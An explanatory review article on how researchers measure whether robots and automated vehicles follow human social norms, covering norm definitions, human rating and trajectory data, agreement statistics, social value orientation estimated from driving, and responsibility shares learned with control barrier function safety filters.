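# Measuring whether autonomous agents follow human social norms

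## Social norms and the human data used to measure them

Robots, self-driving cars and AI agents built on language models increasingly work among people, who expect certain behaviour from anyone sharing a pavement, junction or office with them. Engineers have long scored these machines on whether they finish the task without hitting anything. Researchers now also measure whether the machines behave as people expect, using human data: recordings of how people move, and people's ratings, choices and complaints.

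Take a delivery robot in a narrow hospital corridor. It drives down the middle at walking pace. A visitor on crutches, coming the other way, backs into a doorway to let it by, and it passes a hand's breadth from her foot and delivers its parcel on time. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, list the standard navigation scores, and on these the robot does well. It reached its goal, so its success $S$ is 1. It touched nothing, so its collision count is 0. A third score, success weighted by path length, compares the shortest possible route $\ell$ with the route $p$ that the robot drove:

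$$\text{SPL} = S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(p, \ell)}$$

The robot drove 41 metres when the shortest route was 40, so it scores 0.98. A more considerate robot that pulled into a side bay to let the visitor pass would drive 43 metres and score lower, at 0.93.

Girma (2020) describes a similar real case, in which a delivery robot stopped about a foot from her guide dog's nose and stayed there while she waited for it to roll away. A count of collisions would not include this incident.

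### What people do and what they approve of

A social norm is a shared, often unwritten expectation about how to behave in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) gives the example of how close to stand to someone while talking to them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm more precisely as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too.

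A descriptive norm is what people in a group usually do, and an injunctive norm is what they approve or disapprove of. Malle and colleagues require both for a behavior to count as a social norm. They class taking milk in coffee as a preference because, although the habit is common, nobody objects when a colleague drinks it black. Queueing for the coffee is a norm because people both do it and expect it of others.

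Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, write the same idea as a list of five parts:

$$N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the community (not the success score above), $C$ is the context and $A$ is the action. $D_f$ is the direction and force of the demand, which can range from −1 (the strongest prohibition) through 0 (mere permission) to +1 (the strongest prescription). $P$ is prevalence, the extent to which the community obeys. Any score for norm-following depends on assumptions about all five, whether or not its designers stated them.

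Some researchers define both kinds of norm as beliefs about other people. The think tank Hot or Cool, for example, defines a descriptive norm as what a person thinks most people do, and an injunctive norm as what that person thinks others expect. The choice of definition matters when writing a questionnaire, because people may answer "do you approve?" and "would other people approve?" differently.

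Speeding shows how much people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. Steinbach, McDonough and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Speeding*, surveyed 16,598 US drivers. On average, the drivers expected a limit of 25.8 mph on residential streets and would have set it at 26.2 mph, so the typical driver roughly agrees with the limit. Yet 79% admitted to exceeding the limit by 10 mph on residential or arterial roads, or by 15 mph on highways, including 34% who do so only rarely. In a separate US survey, Zhang and Steinbach (2026), in *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, found that about half of drivers had gone 15 mph over a freeway limit in the previous month, and that speeding drew the least social disapproval of the unsafe behaviours they asked about.

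Roadside counters give a lower figure. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025), 43% of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, and 44% on motorways. Only 4% and 7%, respectively, exceeded it by more than 10 mph. The figure was 76% at a few 20 mph sites, which the department calls unrepresentative. The survey and the roadside data come from different countries and also measure different things. A survey counts drivers who ever speed, while a roadside counter records how many passing cars are speeding, so most drivers can speed at times even if most passing cars are within the limit.

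A self-driving car that holds exactly to the speed limit does what most drivers endorse. It may also annoy the people behind it, about half of whom, judging by the answers Steinbach and colleagues collected, think it safer to keep up with traffic than to obey the limit. The same car could score well on a measure based on approval and badly on one based on recorded speeds, even if both were calculated correctly.

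### Why norms are hard to measure

Norms depend heavily on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library, a beach and a boardroom, and gave them up to a minute per picture to type what people are supposed to do there, or what they are not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. The scenes were very different from each other, which must have raised these numbers, but a robot's good behaviour in a library is still weak evidence of how it would behave on a beach. Francis and colleagues point out that people also accept a closer pass in a narrow corridor or a lift than in the open, so a fixed minimum distance will be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

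Norms also conflict. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor should give politeness less weight than one delivering the post in the same hospital. Even without a conflict, normally considerate behavior such as yielding or stopping can go wrong when a machine applies the norm badly. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) describes a robot that kept moving into the man's way. Its maker, Serve Robotics, said a system meant to predict pedestrians' paths and yield to them had instead made the robot impede him. The robot then came to a full stop, its fail-safe state, and he ran into it.

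Groups differ in what they expect, and the most convenient group to study is often the wrong one. Some of the roboticists whose discussions informed the paper by Francis and colleagues had seen robots reliably avoid collisions around the development team and then bump into visitors, probably because the developers had unknowingly learned to keep out of the way. The roboticists also reported that newcomers forgive a robot's errors less readily than robot researchers do. These reports are anecdotal, but they fit the findings of studies on familiarity with robots and are a good reason to ask who supplied the data behind any score.

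Finally, people rarely write norms down. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017), a news release from the US defence research agency, describes a phone ringing in a quiet library. Its owner silences it, whispers, and goes outside to talk. No sign lists those steps. Where a written rule exists, the norm may differ from it. The drivers in the survey by Steinbach and colleagues said, on average, that "speeding" on a street with a 25 mph limit starts at 33 mph.

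### Four kinds of human data

Social norms are not set out in a rulebook, so a measure has to draw on evidence from people. There are four main sources of this evidence, and each is incomplete.

Recorded behaviour is the natural evidence for descriptive norms. It includes traffic counts and, above all, trajectories, which give an agent's position and speed at each moment. It is weak evidence for prohibitions, because when people obey one there is usually nothing to see. It also includes behaviour that reflects wants rather than norms. In an example from Malle and colleagues, many people at the beach on a hot day eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Clues to the difference are that people queue in much the same way as one another and give something up by waiting, whereas they eat the ice cream however they like.

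Ratings come closer to injunctive norms. A person watches or experiences some behaviour and grades it, for example by answering "How safe was the robot's motion?" on a scale from unsafe to safe. Francis and colleagues treat ratings from people directly involved in the encounter as the gold standard, but these ratings are expensive, vary a lot in small studies, and disturb the encounter if researchers ask for them too often. Answers also depend on the form of the question. When Malle and colleagues had people type norms from memory, only a few norms drew wide agreement. When they showed another group a list of actions and asked for a yes or no, more than nine in ten recognised the prescriptions that belonged to the scene. But this group also said yes to about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes, so some of the agreement probably came from the format.

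Choosing between alternatives is easier for people than rating them. Someone sees two ways of passing the visitor in the corridor and picks the better one, so people do not have to agree on what a 7 out of 10 means. The choices rank the alternatives but do not show whether the preferred one was acceptable, since both robots may have been rude. The ranking can also depend on whom the person is choosing for. In the survey by Steinbach and colleagues, 40% of drivers wanted other people's cars to have a speed limiter that the driver can override, but did not want one in their own next car. Asking people about everyone else's cars gets closer to measuring a norm than asking about their own, which measures a preference.

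When people think someone has broken a norm, they may sanction them with a honk, a complaint or a telling-off. Sanctions are strong evidence of disapproval, partly because they take some effort, but their meaning can be ambiguous. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, note that a driver may honk to admonish or to warn of danger. Their formal model counts it as approval whenever one agent could punish another and does not. That is convenient for a simulation, but on a real street a driver may stay silent only because they were not paying attention. Sanctions are also sparse. In a Next City story carried by the broadcaster WDBO, an official in Santa Monica, where 50 to 100 delivery robots operate, called complaints about them "pretty infrequent". This could be because the robots behave well, or because people who have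 to step around one do not know whom to call.

### Hand-crafted and learned measures

Designers can turn such data into a score in two ways. One is a hand-crafted measure, which uses a formula they chose, such as the smallest distance to a person, or a check of whether that distance meets a threshold of 0.5 metres. This measure is easy to compute and always gives the same score for the same input. Designers can use the human data to justify the threshold.

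For a learned measure, designers fit the parameters to human data. A very simple one might predict a person's rating from the robot's distance $d$ and speed $v$:

$$\text{predicted rating} = w_0 + w_1 d + w_2 v$$

A program adjusts the three weights until the predictions are as close as possible to people's ratings. Real learned measures work on the same principle, but often use neural networks with far more weights. They can pick up patterns that no designer thought of, as well as the raters' quirks. In 2023, Francis and colleagues judged that no existing learned measure suited every application, and recommended a common set of hand-crafted measures alongside properly tested surveys.

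### Validity, reliability and interpretability

A driving test is a familiar measure of behaviour, and it illustrates three properties that any such measure needs.

Validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. A driving test that consisted only of parking would have poor validity as a test of safe driving, however carefully the examiner marked it.

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when raters, occasions or samples change. If a learner driver passes with one examiner and fails with another after the same drive, the test is unreliable. A test can be perfectly reliable and still invalid, as the parking test would be if it gave the same result every time.

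Interpretability is how well a person can see why an agent received its score. For example, a learner driver who fails a test can know what went wrong, and dispute it, only if the examiner gives a reason ("did not check mirror before turning") and not just the word "fail".

### Correlation, mean absolute error and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually check a measure against human judgements with one of a few standard statistics. Suppose people rate four robot runs 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10 on average, and a measure gives the same runs 5, 6, 7 and 8.

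Correlation expresses how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one goes up exactly as the other goes down) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. With $x_i$ for the human rating of run $i$, $y_i$ for the measure's score, and bars for averages, the usual version is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

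In the example, $r$ is exactly 1 because the measure rises by one point for every two-point rise in the human ratings. Even so, the measure gives a middling score of 5 to a run that people thought was terrible.

Mean absolute error catches this. It is the average size of the gap between score and rating, ignoring direction:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |x_i - y_i|$$

The gaps are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the average error is 1.5 points. A small error can also mislead. If people rate four other runs 6, 7, 7 and 8, a measure that always outputs 7 has an average error of only 0.5 points, but it cannot tell a good run from a bad one.

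Cohen's kappa is for categories, such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", and most often for comparing two raters. Raw agreement overstates how much two raters have in common, because they will agree some of the time by luck. Kappa corrects for this, with $p_o$ for the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ for the share that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two people judge 100 encounters and each calls 90 of them acceptable. They agree on 88 (84 acceptable and 4 unacceptable). If each had assigned the same number of labels at random, they would still agree about 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is low despite the 88% agreement because each rater called ten encounters unacceptable, and only four of those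 were the same.

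## Social value orientation: how much weight a driver gives to others

When a driver brakes to let another car merge, a recording shows the gap opening but not whether the driver was being considerate or protecting their own car. Social value orientation (SVO) is the weight a person gives to someone else's gains relative to their own, expressed as an angle. Researchers estimate SVO from trajectories, so in principle they can also estimate it for a self-driving car and compare the result with that of human drivers.

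### From dividing money to sharing a road

The angle comes from social psychology, where researchers ask people to divide money with a stranger. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which uses language models to model individual people's decisions, includes typical instructions for this task. Participants imagine an anonymous partner, see nine ways to split the money, and pick the one they prefer.

One common version, the slider measure, uses six such choices. The scorer averages what the participant took for themselves, $\bar{c}_{self}$, and what they gave the other person, $\bar{c}_{other}$. The angle, as *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) sets out, is then

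$$\varphi = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{c}_{other} - 50}{\bar{c}_{self} - 50}\right)$$

Someone who averages 85 for themselves and 70 for the other person has an angle of about 30°. That makes them cooperative (or "prosocial"), a label that covers angles from 22.45° to 57.15°. Altruists have angles above that range, individualists have angles between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive people have angles below −12.04°.

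Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied the angle to driving. They cite psychological studies in which about half of people are prosocial and about 40% individualistic, so a model that treats every driver as selfish will often be wrong. In their version, a driver chooses the action with the highest utility:

$$U = \cos(\varphi)\, r_{self} + \sin(\varphi)\, r_{other}$$

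The rewards $r$ can include progress, comfort and distance from other cars. At 0° the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the driver counts only their own reward. At 45° both rewards get the same weight, and at 90° only the other driver's reward counts. A negative angle describes a competitive driver, who gains when the other loses.

In the money task, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows exactly what each choice cost, but researchers studying drivers have to estimate the payoffs as well as the angle. Most of the problems with the measure come from this.

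### Inferring the angle from a trajectory

Suppose that yielding costs a driver 2 units of reward and gives the other driver 3, and that not yielding leaves both at 0. The driver yields only if

$$-2\cos\varphi + 3\sin\varphi > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \tan\varphi > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A driver who yields must therefore have an angle above about 34°, and one who refuses must have an angle below that. A single choice gives only a bound, so narrowing the range requires more choices or the finer detail of a whole trajectory.

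Now suppose the driver actually lost 1 by yielding. The bound falls to about 18°. The driver did the same thing in both cases, but on the psychologists' cut-offs the first calculation rules out an individualist and the second does not. Doubling the assumed benefit to the other driver, from 3 to 6, would have lowered the bound by the same amount. We therefore cannot tell from the recording alone whether the driver was generous or had little to lose.

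To study real traffic, researchers first choose which goals to assume drivers have, such as making progress and keeping clear of other cars. They then usually estimate how much each goal matters with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from recorded behaviour the rewards that would make that behaviour a sensible choice.

Schwarting and colleagues then try a range of candidate angles. Each driver's best move depends on what the other does, so for each angle the researchers solve the encounter as a game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own. In the predicted trajectory, the driver might brake if the angle is 45° and carry on if it is 0°.

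Finally, they compare the predicted trajectories with the real one. A candidate angle is more likely if its predicted trajectory is closer to the real one. They repeat the comparison as the cars move, so the estimate can change during the encounter.

Real drivers do not always pick the best action, and Schwarting and colleagues also use a model that allows for this. In it, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its utility. For the yielding example, where refusing has a utility of 0, this gives

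$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{e^{U}}{e^{U} + 1}, \quad U = -2\cos\varphi + 3\sin\varphi$$

A driver at 45° would yield about 67% of the time and a driver at 0° about 12% of the time. Seeing a driver yield once therefore multiplies the odds that the driver is at 45° rather than 0° by between five and six, but it does not rule out 0°.

### Tests on recorded traffic

Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 merges recorded on Highway 101, taken from NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle trajectories. Their baseline was a model in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes. They scaled the errors (the mean squared distance between predicted and actual positions) so that the baseline's error was 1.

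| Model | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Drivers treat one another as obstacles | 1.000 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best single angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

The 25% improvement in the paper's abstract is the drop in error from the first row to the last. About 5 points of it come from modelling the encounter as a game. The fairer test of the angle itself is to compare the last row with the game between selfish drivers, which shows a drop in error of about 20%.

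The better predictions are useful, but they do not prove that the angle measures regard for others. An extra number that tracks how willing a driver currently seems to slow down could improve predictions whatever the driver's motive.

The estimates also vary more than a personality trait should. In one merge, the driver in the target lane at first looked selfish and left too small a gap. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimated angle rose. After the other car merged, the driver closed the gap and looked selfish again. In a simulation with a true angle of 80°, the estimate was accurate only while the two cars strongly affected each other.

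Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers already in the lane (p < 0.002). People may really behave more competitively when merging. But a driver running out of ramp has more to lose by waiting, and if the assumed rewards understate that loss, an ordinary driver will look competitive.

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, changed what the angle weighs. Avoiding a crash benefits both drivers, so it does not fit neatly under "own reward" or "other's reward". They split the rewards into individual ones, for moving along the intended path, and group ones, for keeping the two cars apart:

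$$U = \cos(\theta)\, Z(R_I) + \sin(\theta)\, Z(R_G)$$

The function $Z$ puts the two rewards on a comparable scale. An angle of 45° now means equal weight on one's own progress and on shared safety, so angles from the two papers are not interchangeable.

Zhao and colleagues filmed a Shanghai junction for 100 minutes in the afternoon rush hour and identified 613 pairs of left-turning and oncoming cars. They predicted each car's movement 1.2 seconds ahead. Estimating the angle cut the average position error by 9.0%, and the error at the end of the 1.2 seconds by 14.5%, compared with the same model without that step. However, they tuned the model's other settings on the same recordings. They also say it is unclear whether the driving patterns they found carry over to other kinds of encounter.

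### Automated vehicles in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses the angle more often to build and test automated vehicles than to grade them. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates the angles of surrounding vehicles to predict where they will go. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) assigns angles to automated and human-driven vehicles in a model of congestion at a bottleneck. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) uses social preferences to generate simulated traffic that ranges from cooperative to highly adversarial. These preferences describe the traffic, not how well an automated car handles it.

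*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses a related method and comes closer to judging real automated cars. It examines 7,636 lane changes from recordings published by the self-driving company Waymo, covering both the car changing lanes and the car behind it in the new lane. A clustering program sorted the cars into two groups by features such as how long the lane change took and how sharply the car crossed the line. The researchers labelled one group "cooperative" and the other "defective", then estimated the utilities behind each kind of behaviour.

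In both roles, a larger share of Waymo's cars than of human-driven cars fell into the cooperative group. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are open to interpretation and, because of inaccuracies in the data, offer the study as a method rather than a verdict. Their caution seems right to me given what the features capture, since a slow, shallow lane change may come from software tuned for a smooth ride.

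They also found that drivers rarely faced a social dilemma, in which cooperating helps both drivers but leaves the cooperator open to exploitation. The driver changing lanes faced one in about 4% of cases, and the driver behind in about 11%. Schwarting and colleagues had described driving as a series of them. If such dilemmas are this rare, many lane changes may provide little evidence of how either driver weighs the other's interests.

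### Objections to inferring motives

*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) gives three reasons not to treat the weight a driver puts on others' welfare as a measure of responsibility.

Researchers do not know drivers' objectives. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate them, but this is still difficult, especially when several drivers are reacting to each other. *SocialDriveGen* adds that drivers usually cannot see each other's goals either. A driver might know that braking hard would alarm the person behind, but not that this person is late for a flight. On this view, drivers can consider only what they can infer about others, such as their safety and comfort.

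A driver's objective also mixes several motives. In the yielding example, suppose that refusing to yield risks a crash, and that avoiding this risk is worth 3 units to the driver. Yielding then leaves the driver 1 unit better off, so even a selfish driver will do it. The lower bound on the driver's angle falls from 34° to about −18°, so a mildly competitive driver would yield too. A researcher who left the crash risk out of the driver's own reward would mistake self-protection for concern for others.

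The angle also records only the ratio between the two weights, so it cannot distinguish a driver who cares strongly about both people from one who cares little about either. *SocialDriveGen* similarly argues that a single angle fails to separate reckless drivers from selfish ones.

Remy and colleagues also object that the method assumes drivers choose nearly the best action for their objectives. The exponential model above allows for random mistakes, but not all mistakes are random. For example, a driver who never saw the merging car will not yield, and will look selfish. Remy and colleagues prefer to measure how far each driver deviates from their intended action to keep the encounter safe.

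Zhao and colleagues concede that their choice of rewards is somewhat subjective, but they also give the best reply to this concern. They re-estimated the angles for one left turn using two other utility functions, one with a different efficiency formula and one with an added comfort term. The precision varied, but the angles rose and fell in the same pattern. They argue that the estimates depend mainly on the observed trajectories, and that a better utility function makes the estimates more reliable.

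This is a fair defence of using the angle to follow changes within an encounter, though it rests on a single event. It supports the angle's exact value less well. Comparing two drivers under the same assumed rewards helps only if the rewards fit both equally well, which is doubtful when one is a person and the other is a machine. For example, a car programmed to avoid hard braking may leave large gaps for its own passengers' comfort, but it could look altruistic if scored with rewards learned from human drivers.

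### Whether any angle follows the norm

Even a perfectly estimated angle would need a standard to compare it with. The human average could serve, but it depends on who has priority. In the Shanghai recordings, left-turning drivers who gave way averaged about 11°, while the oncoming drivers, who had the right of way, averaged about 1°. An oncoming car with a social value orientation of 45° would therefore be unusually accommodating.

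Some competitive driving also seems to be normal. Among the left-turning drivers who went first, Zhao and colleagues found a cooperative group averaging about 15° and a competitive group averaging about −19°. The competitive group tended to start with more time to spare (3.5 seconds against 2.8, just short of statistical significance). The time between the first car passing and the second did not differ significantly between the groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the competitive drivers were making clear that they would not yield, which helps the other driver plan.

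In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the outcome of a competitive turn depended on the situation. A turn that began with a 2.5-second advantage ended in a collision, while one that began with 3.5 seconds did not. Because the safer kind recurs in the recordings, they infer that people accept it, but they did not ask anyone. Their evidence is therefore about a descriptive norm, meaning what drivers commonly do, and the other drivers may have disapproved.

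Another standard is the angle that works best for traffic as a whole. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, trained automated cars in a simulated motorway merge and found that a level of altruism between selfish and selfless was best for flow and safety. People might not expect or approve of that level, though. A car that lets in every merging vehicle may please those drivers but infuriate the ones queuing behind it, whose losses are left out of a formula for two drivers.

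A higher angle is also not always better, because people adapt to the car. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of other human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the human-driven cars, and a similar difference remained when the researchers matched the speeds. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they expect to give way, or they may trust it to brake smoothly. Cut-ins under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), which fits the second explanation somewhat better.

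Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) likewise found in a driving-simulator study, *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, that people drove differently depending on whether an automated car yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared the same three kinds of car and found that drivers had better experiences and less stress with the responsive one, which had learned from human driving, than with those designed always or never to yield.

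This is evidence against treating any fixed angle as the norm. People seem to expect something closer to a rule for changing the angle as the encounter unfolds. Zhao and colleagues wrote a simple rule for their own planner, which drives at −22.5° if the other driver is clearly cooperative or the car has more than a 3-second advantage, and at 45° otherwise. They derived the rule from how Shanghai drivers behave at one junction, and finding out whether people there also approve of it would require asking them.

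## Responsibility shares learned from recorded driving

When two cars head for the same gap, at least one driver has to slow down or steer away. Researchers use that response to estimate the driver's social value orientation, which is how much the driver cares about the other person. Responsibility is only the share that one agent contributes to keeping the encounter safe, whatever the motive. Since 2023, researchers have trained models to estimate these shares from recorded driving.

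Learning responsibility shares from recorded driving requires a definition of safety, which comes from control engineering. It also requires an assumption about what each driver wanted to do, and that assumption causes most of the problems.

### Control barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function assigns each situation a number that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A rule limits how fast the number may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the number approaches zero.

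For a car approaching a parked van, the number could be the gap minus 5 metres. Suppose the rule lets it fall by at most half its current value per second. At a gap of 25 metres, the number is 20, so the car may approach at up to 10 m/s. At 7 metres, the number is 2 and the limit is 1 m/s. At 5 metres, the car may not come any closer.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. Let $x$ be the state of the system (such as positions and speeds), $u$ the controls (such as acceleration and steering) and $b(x)$ the safety number. The controls must satisfy

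$$\dot{b}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$$

Here $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. In the van example, $\alpha(b) = b/2$. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available control satisfies the inequality.

Some earlier definitions did not let $b$ fall at all, so a car 100 metres from the van could not approach it. The newer rule allows the approach and still guarantees that a car that starts safe stays safe. If noise or a modelling error puts the car slightly too close, the same rule makes it return to a safe distance.

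A safety filter applies this rule to a machine's plans. It takes the control that the machine wants to use, $u^{des}$, and changes it as little as possible:

$$\min_u \; \|u - u^{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{b}(x, u) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$$

When the car is 25 metres from the van, the filter cuts a proposed approach speed of 12 m/s to 10 m/s but leaves one of 8 m/s unchanged. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that the method works with any controller because the filter needs only the proposed command.

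Researchers studying responsibility use these filters, which engineers designed to keep machines safe, to describe how people drive. They treat recorded drivers as if a filter had adjusted their intended actions.

### Dividing the adjustment between drivers

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, apply a single filter to everyone in an encounter. The paper appeared at the American Control Conference in 2025, and two of its authors also wrote the 2026 paper whose objections to social value orientation came up earlier. Their filter gives each agent $i$ a weight, $\gamma_i$:

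$$\min_{u_1, \dots, u_N} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \gamma_i \, \|u_i - u_i^{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{b}(x, u_1, \dots, u_N) \ge -\alpha(b(x))$$

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The full formula has two more terms. One discourages large controls, and the other lets the filter break the safety rule, with a large penalty, when the cars cannot meet it.

An agent with a higher $\gamma$ has less responsibility. The weight $\gamma$ sets how heavily the filter penalizes an agent's departure from its desired control, so the filter mostly adjusts the controls of agents with a low $\gamma$. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0 bears all the responsibility.

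Suppose two cars must together give up 3 m/s² of acceleration to stay safe, and ignore the two extra terms. If the cars give up $a_1$ and $a_2$, the filter minimises $\gamma_1 a_1^2 + \gamma_2 a_2^2$ with $a_1 + a_2 = 3$. At the minimum $\gamma_1 a_1 = \gamma_2 a_2$, which gives

$$a_1 = 3\gamma_2, \qquad a_2 = 3\gamma_1$$

With $\gamma = (0.8, 0.2)$, the first car gives up 0.6 m/s² and the second gives up 2.4 m/s², so the car with the larger weight makes the smaller adjustment.

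### Learning the weights without labels

Nobody can label a recording with the correct $\gamma$, but the recording does contain the controls that drivers used. The program therefore guesses $\gamma$, solves the filter problem, and checks how far the predicted controls are from the recorded ones. It then adjusts the guess to reduce the error:

$$\min_\gamma \; \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta\big(u^{(k)}, \, \hat{u}^{(k)}(\gamma)\big)$$

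Here $u^{(k)}$ is the set of controls recorded at moment $k$, $\hat{u}^{(k)}(\gamma)$ is the filter's prediction and $\Delta$ measures the distance between them.

In the two-car example, a first guess of $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ predicts that each car gives up 1.5 m/s². The recorded values are 0.6 and 2.4, so the squared errors add up to 1.62. Raising $\gamma_1$ to 0.51 lowers the total to 1.51, and the program keeps raising $\gamma_1$ until it reaches 0.8, where the error is zero.

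The program uses the derivative of the error with respect to $\gamma$ to determine whether to raise or lower $\gamma$. Because the prediction is the solution of an optimisation problem, computing this derivative requires differentiating through that problem. Software can do this efficiently for problems of this form, and can handle many recorded moments in parallel.

Responsibility also depends on the situation. In the 2024 model, a neural network computes $\gamma$ from the cars' relative positions and speeds, and the program adjusts this network instead of a single number. The network's structure guarantees that if two cars swap places, their responsibility weights swap too.

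### The assumed desired control

The filter requires each driver's desired control, meaning what the driver wanted to do, but a recording shows only what the driver did. The desired control is therefore a kind of reference behaviour, based on an assumption about how the driver would have acted without the conflict.

Suppose the first car in the example wanted to accelerate by 1 m/s² and actually accelerated by 0.4, so it gave up 0.6. An analyst who thinks it wanted 2 m/s² will conclude that it gave up 1.6. The second car still appears to have given up 2.4, and the first car's inferred weight becomes

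$$\gamma_1 = \frac{a_2}{a_1 + a_2} = \frac{2.4}{1.6 + 2.4} = 0.6$$

An overestimate of 1 m/s² lowers the first car's $\gamma$ from 0.8 to 0.6 and raises its apparent share of the responsibility from 20% to 40%, even though the driving is unchanged.

An underestimate of the same size makes the first car appear to have accelerated 0.4 m/s² more than desired, and the formula then fits the recording only if the second car has a negative weight. The 2026 model allows negative weights, on the grounds that an agent may move further from its desired control than safety requires. A negative weight could also mean that the analyst got the desired control wrong.

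Remy and colleagues wrote the desired controls for their 2024 study by hand, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose better ones. The data came from a driving simulator in which two people had to swap lanes within a short distance. Their formula assumes that the driver behind wants to keep their speed and the driver in front wants to pull away. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, it assumes that the front driver wants to accelerate at 1 m/s². A front driver who was content to hold their speed could therefore appear to have made a concession, and the error would be as large as the one in the example.

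When both cars' intended controls are already safe, the safety constraint does not bind, and the filter leaves the controls unchanged. Every $\gamma$ then predicts the same movement, so the recording contains no information about $\gamma$. A neural network will still output a value for such moments, but only by extrapolating from other situations.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2020), in *Parameter Identification for Multirobot Systems Using Optimization-based Controllers*, studied the reverse problem, in which an observer knows the safety rule and tries to infer a robot's goal. When no constraint is binding, the robot uses exactly its desired control, and the observer can recover its goal. When two or more obstacles constrain the robot from different directions, avoiding them completely determines its motion, regardless of its goal.

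The same difficulty applies to drivers. A tight encounter shows who gave way but can hide what each driver wanted. Drivers' preferences are clear when no other traffic is in the way, but such driving doesn't show how they share responsibility. One remedy would be to estimate each driver's preferred speed from stretches of open road and use it to interpret the encounter. This would work better for motorway merges than for junctions, where drivers also slow down for bends and stop lines.

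### Separate limits for each driver

*Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used control barrier functions without requiring the desired control. It measures safety as the smallest distance between two cars over the next second if both hold their speed and heading, minus 0.4 metres. Its model sets a separate limit on how much each driver's actions may reduce this number.

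Suppose the two drivers' accelerating and steering may together lower the number by at most 1 unit per second. An equal split gives each driver an allowance of 0.5. In this model, $\gamma$ is how much a driver must hold back beyond the equal split, so a driver with a $\gamma$ of 0.3 may use only 0.2 units, and one with a $\gamma$ of −0.3 may use 0.8. The encounter stays safe if both drivers keep to their limits and their $\gamma$ values add up to at least zero. A high $\gamma$ means more responsibility here but less in the weighted filter, so comparing numbers from different papers requires checking how each defines $\gamma$.

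Cosner and colleagues recognise that a recording does not show whether a driver held back by choice or because safety required it. Their training method finds the strictest limits that the recorded drivers mostly kept to, so it tends to treat caution as responsibility. A driver who hangs back to read house numbers makes the inferred limit stricter, just as one who hangs back out of care for the car ahead does.

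The model was trained on driving in Boston's Seaport district, taken from the public nuScenes dataset. It learned two patterns that most drivers would recognise. It gave more responsibility to a car following another than to the car in front, and a lot of responsibility to a car waiting at a junction while another crossed.

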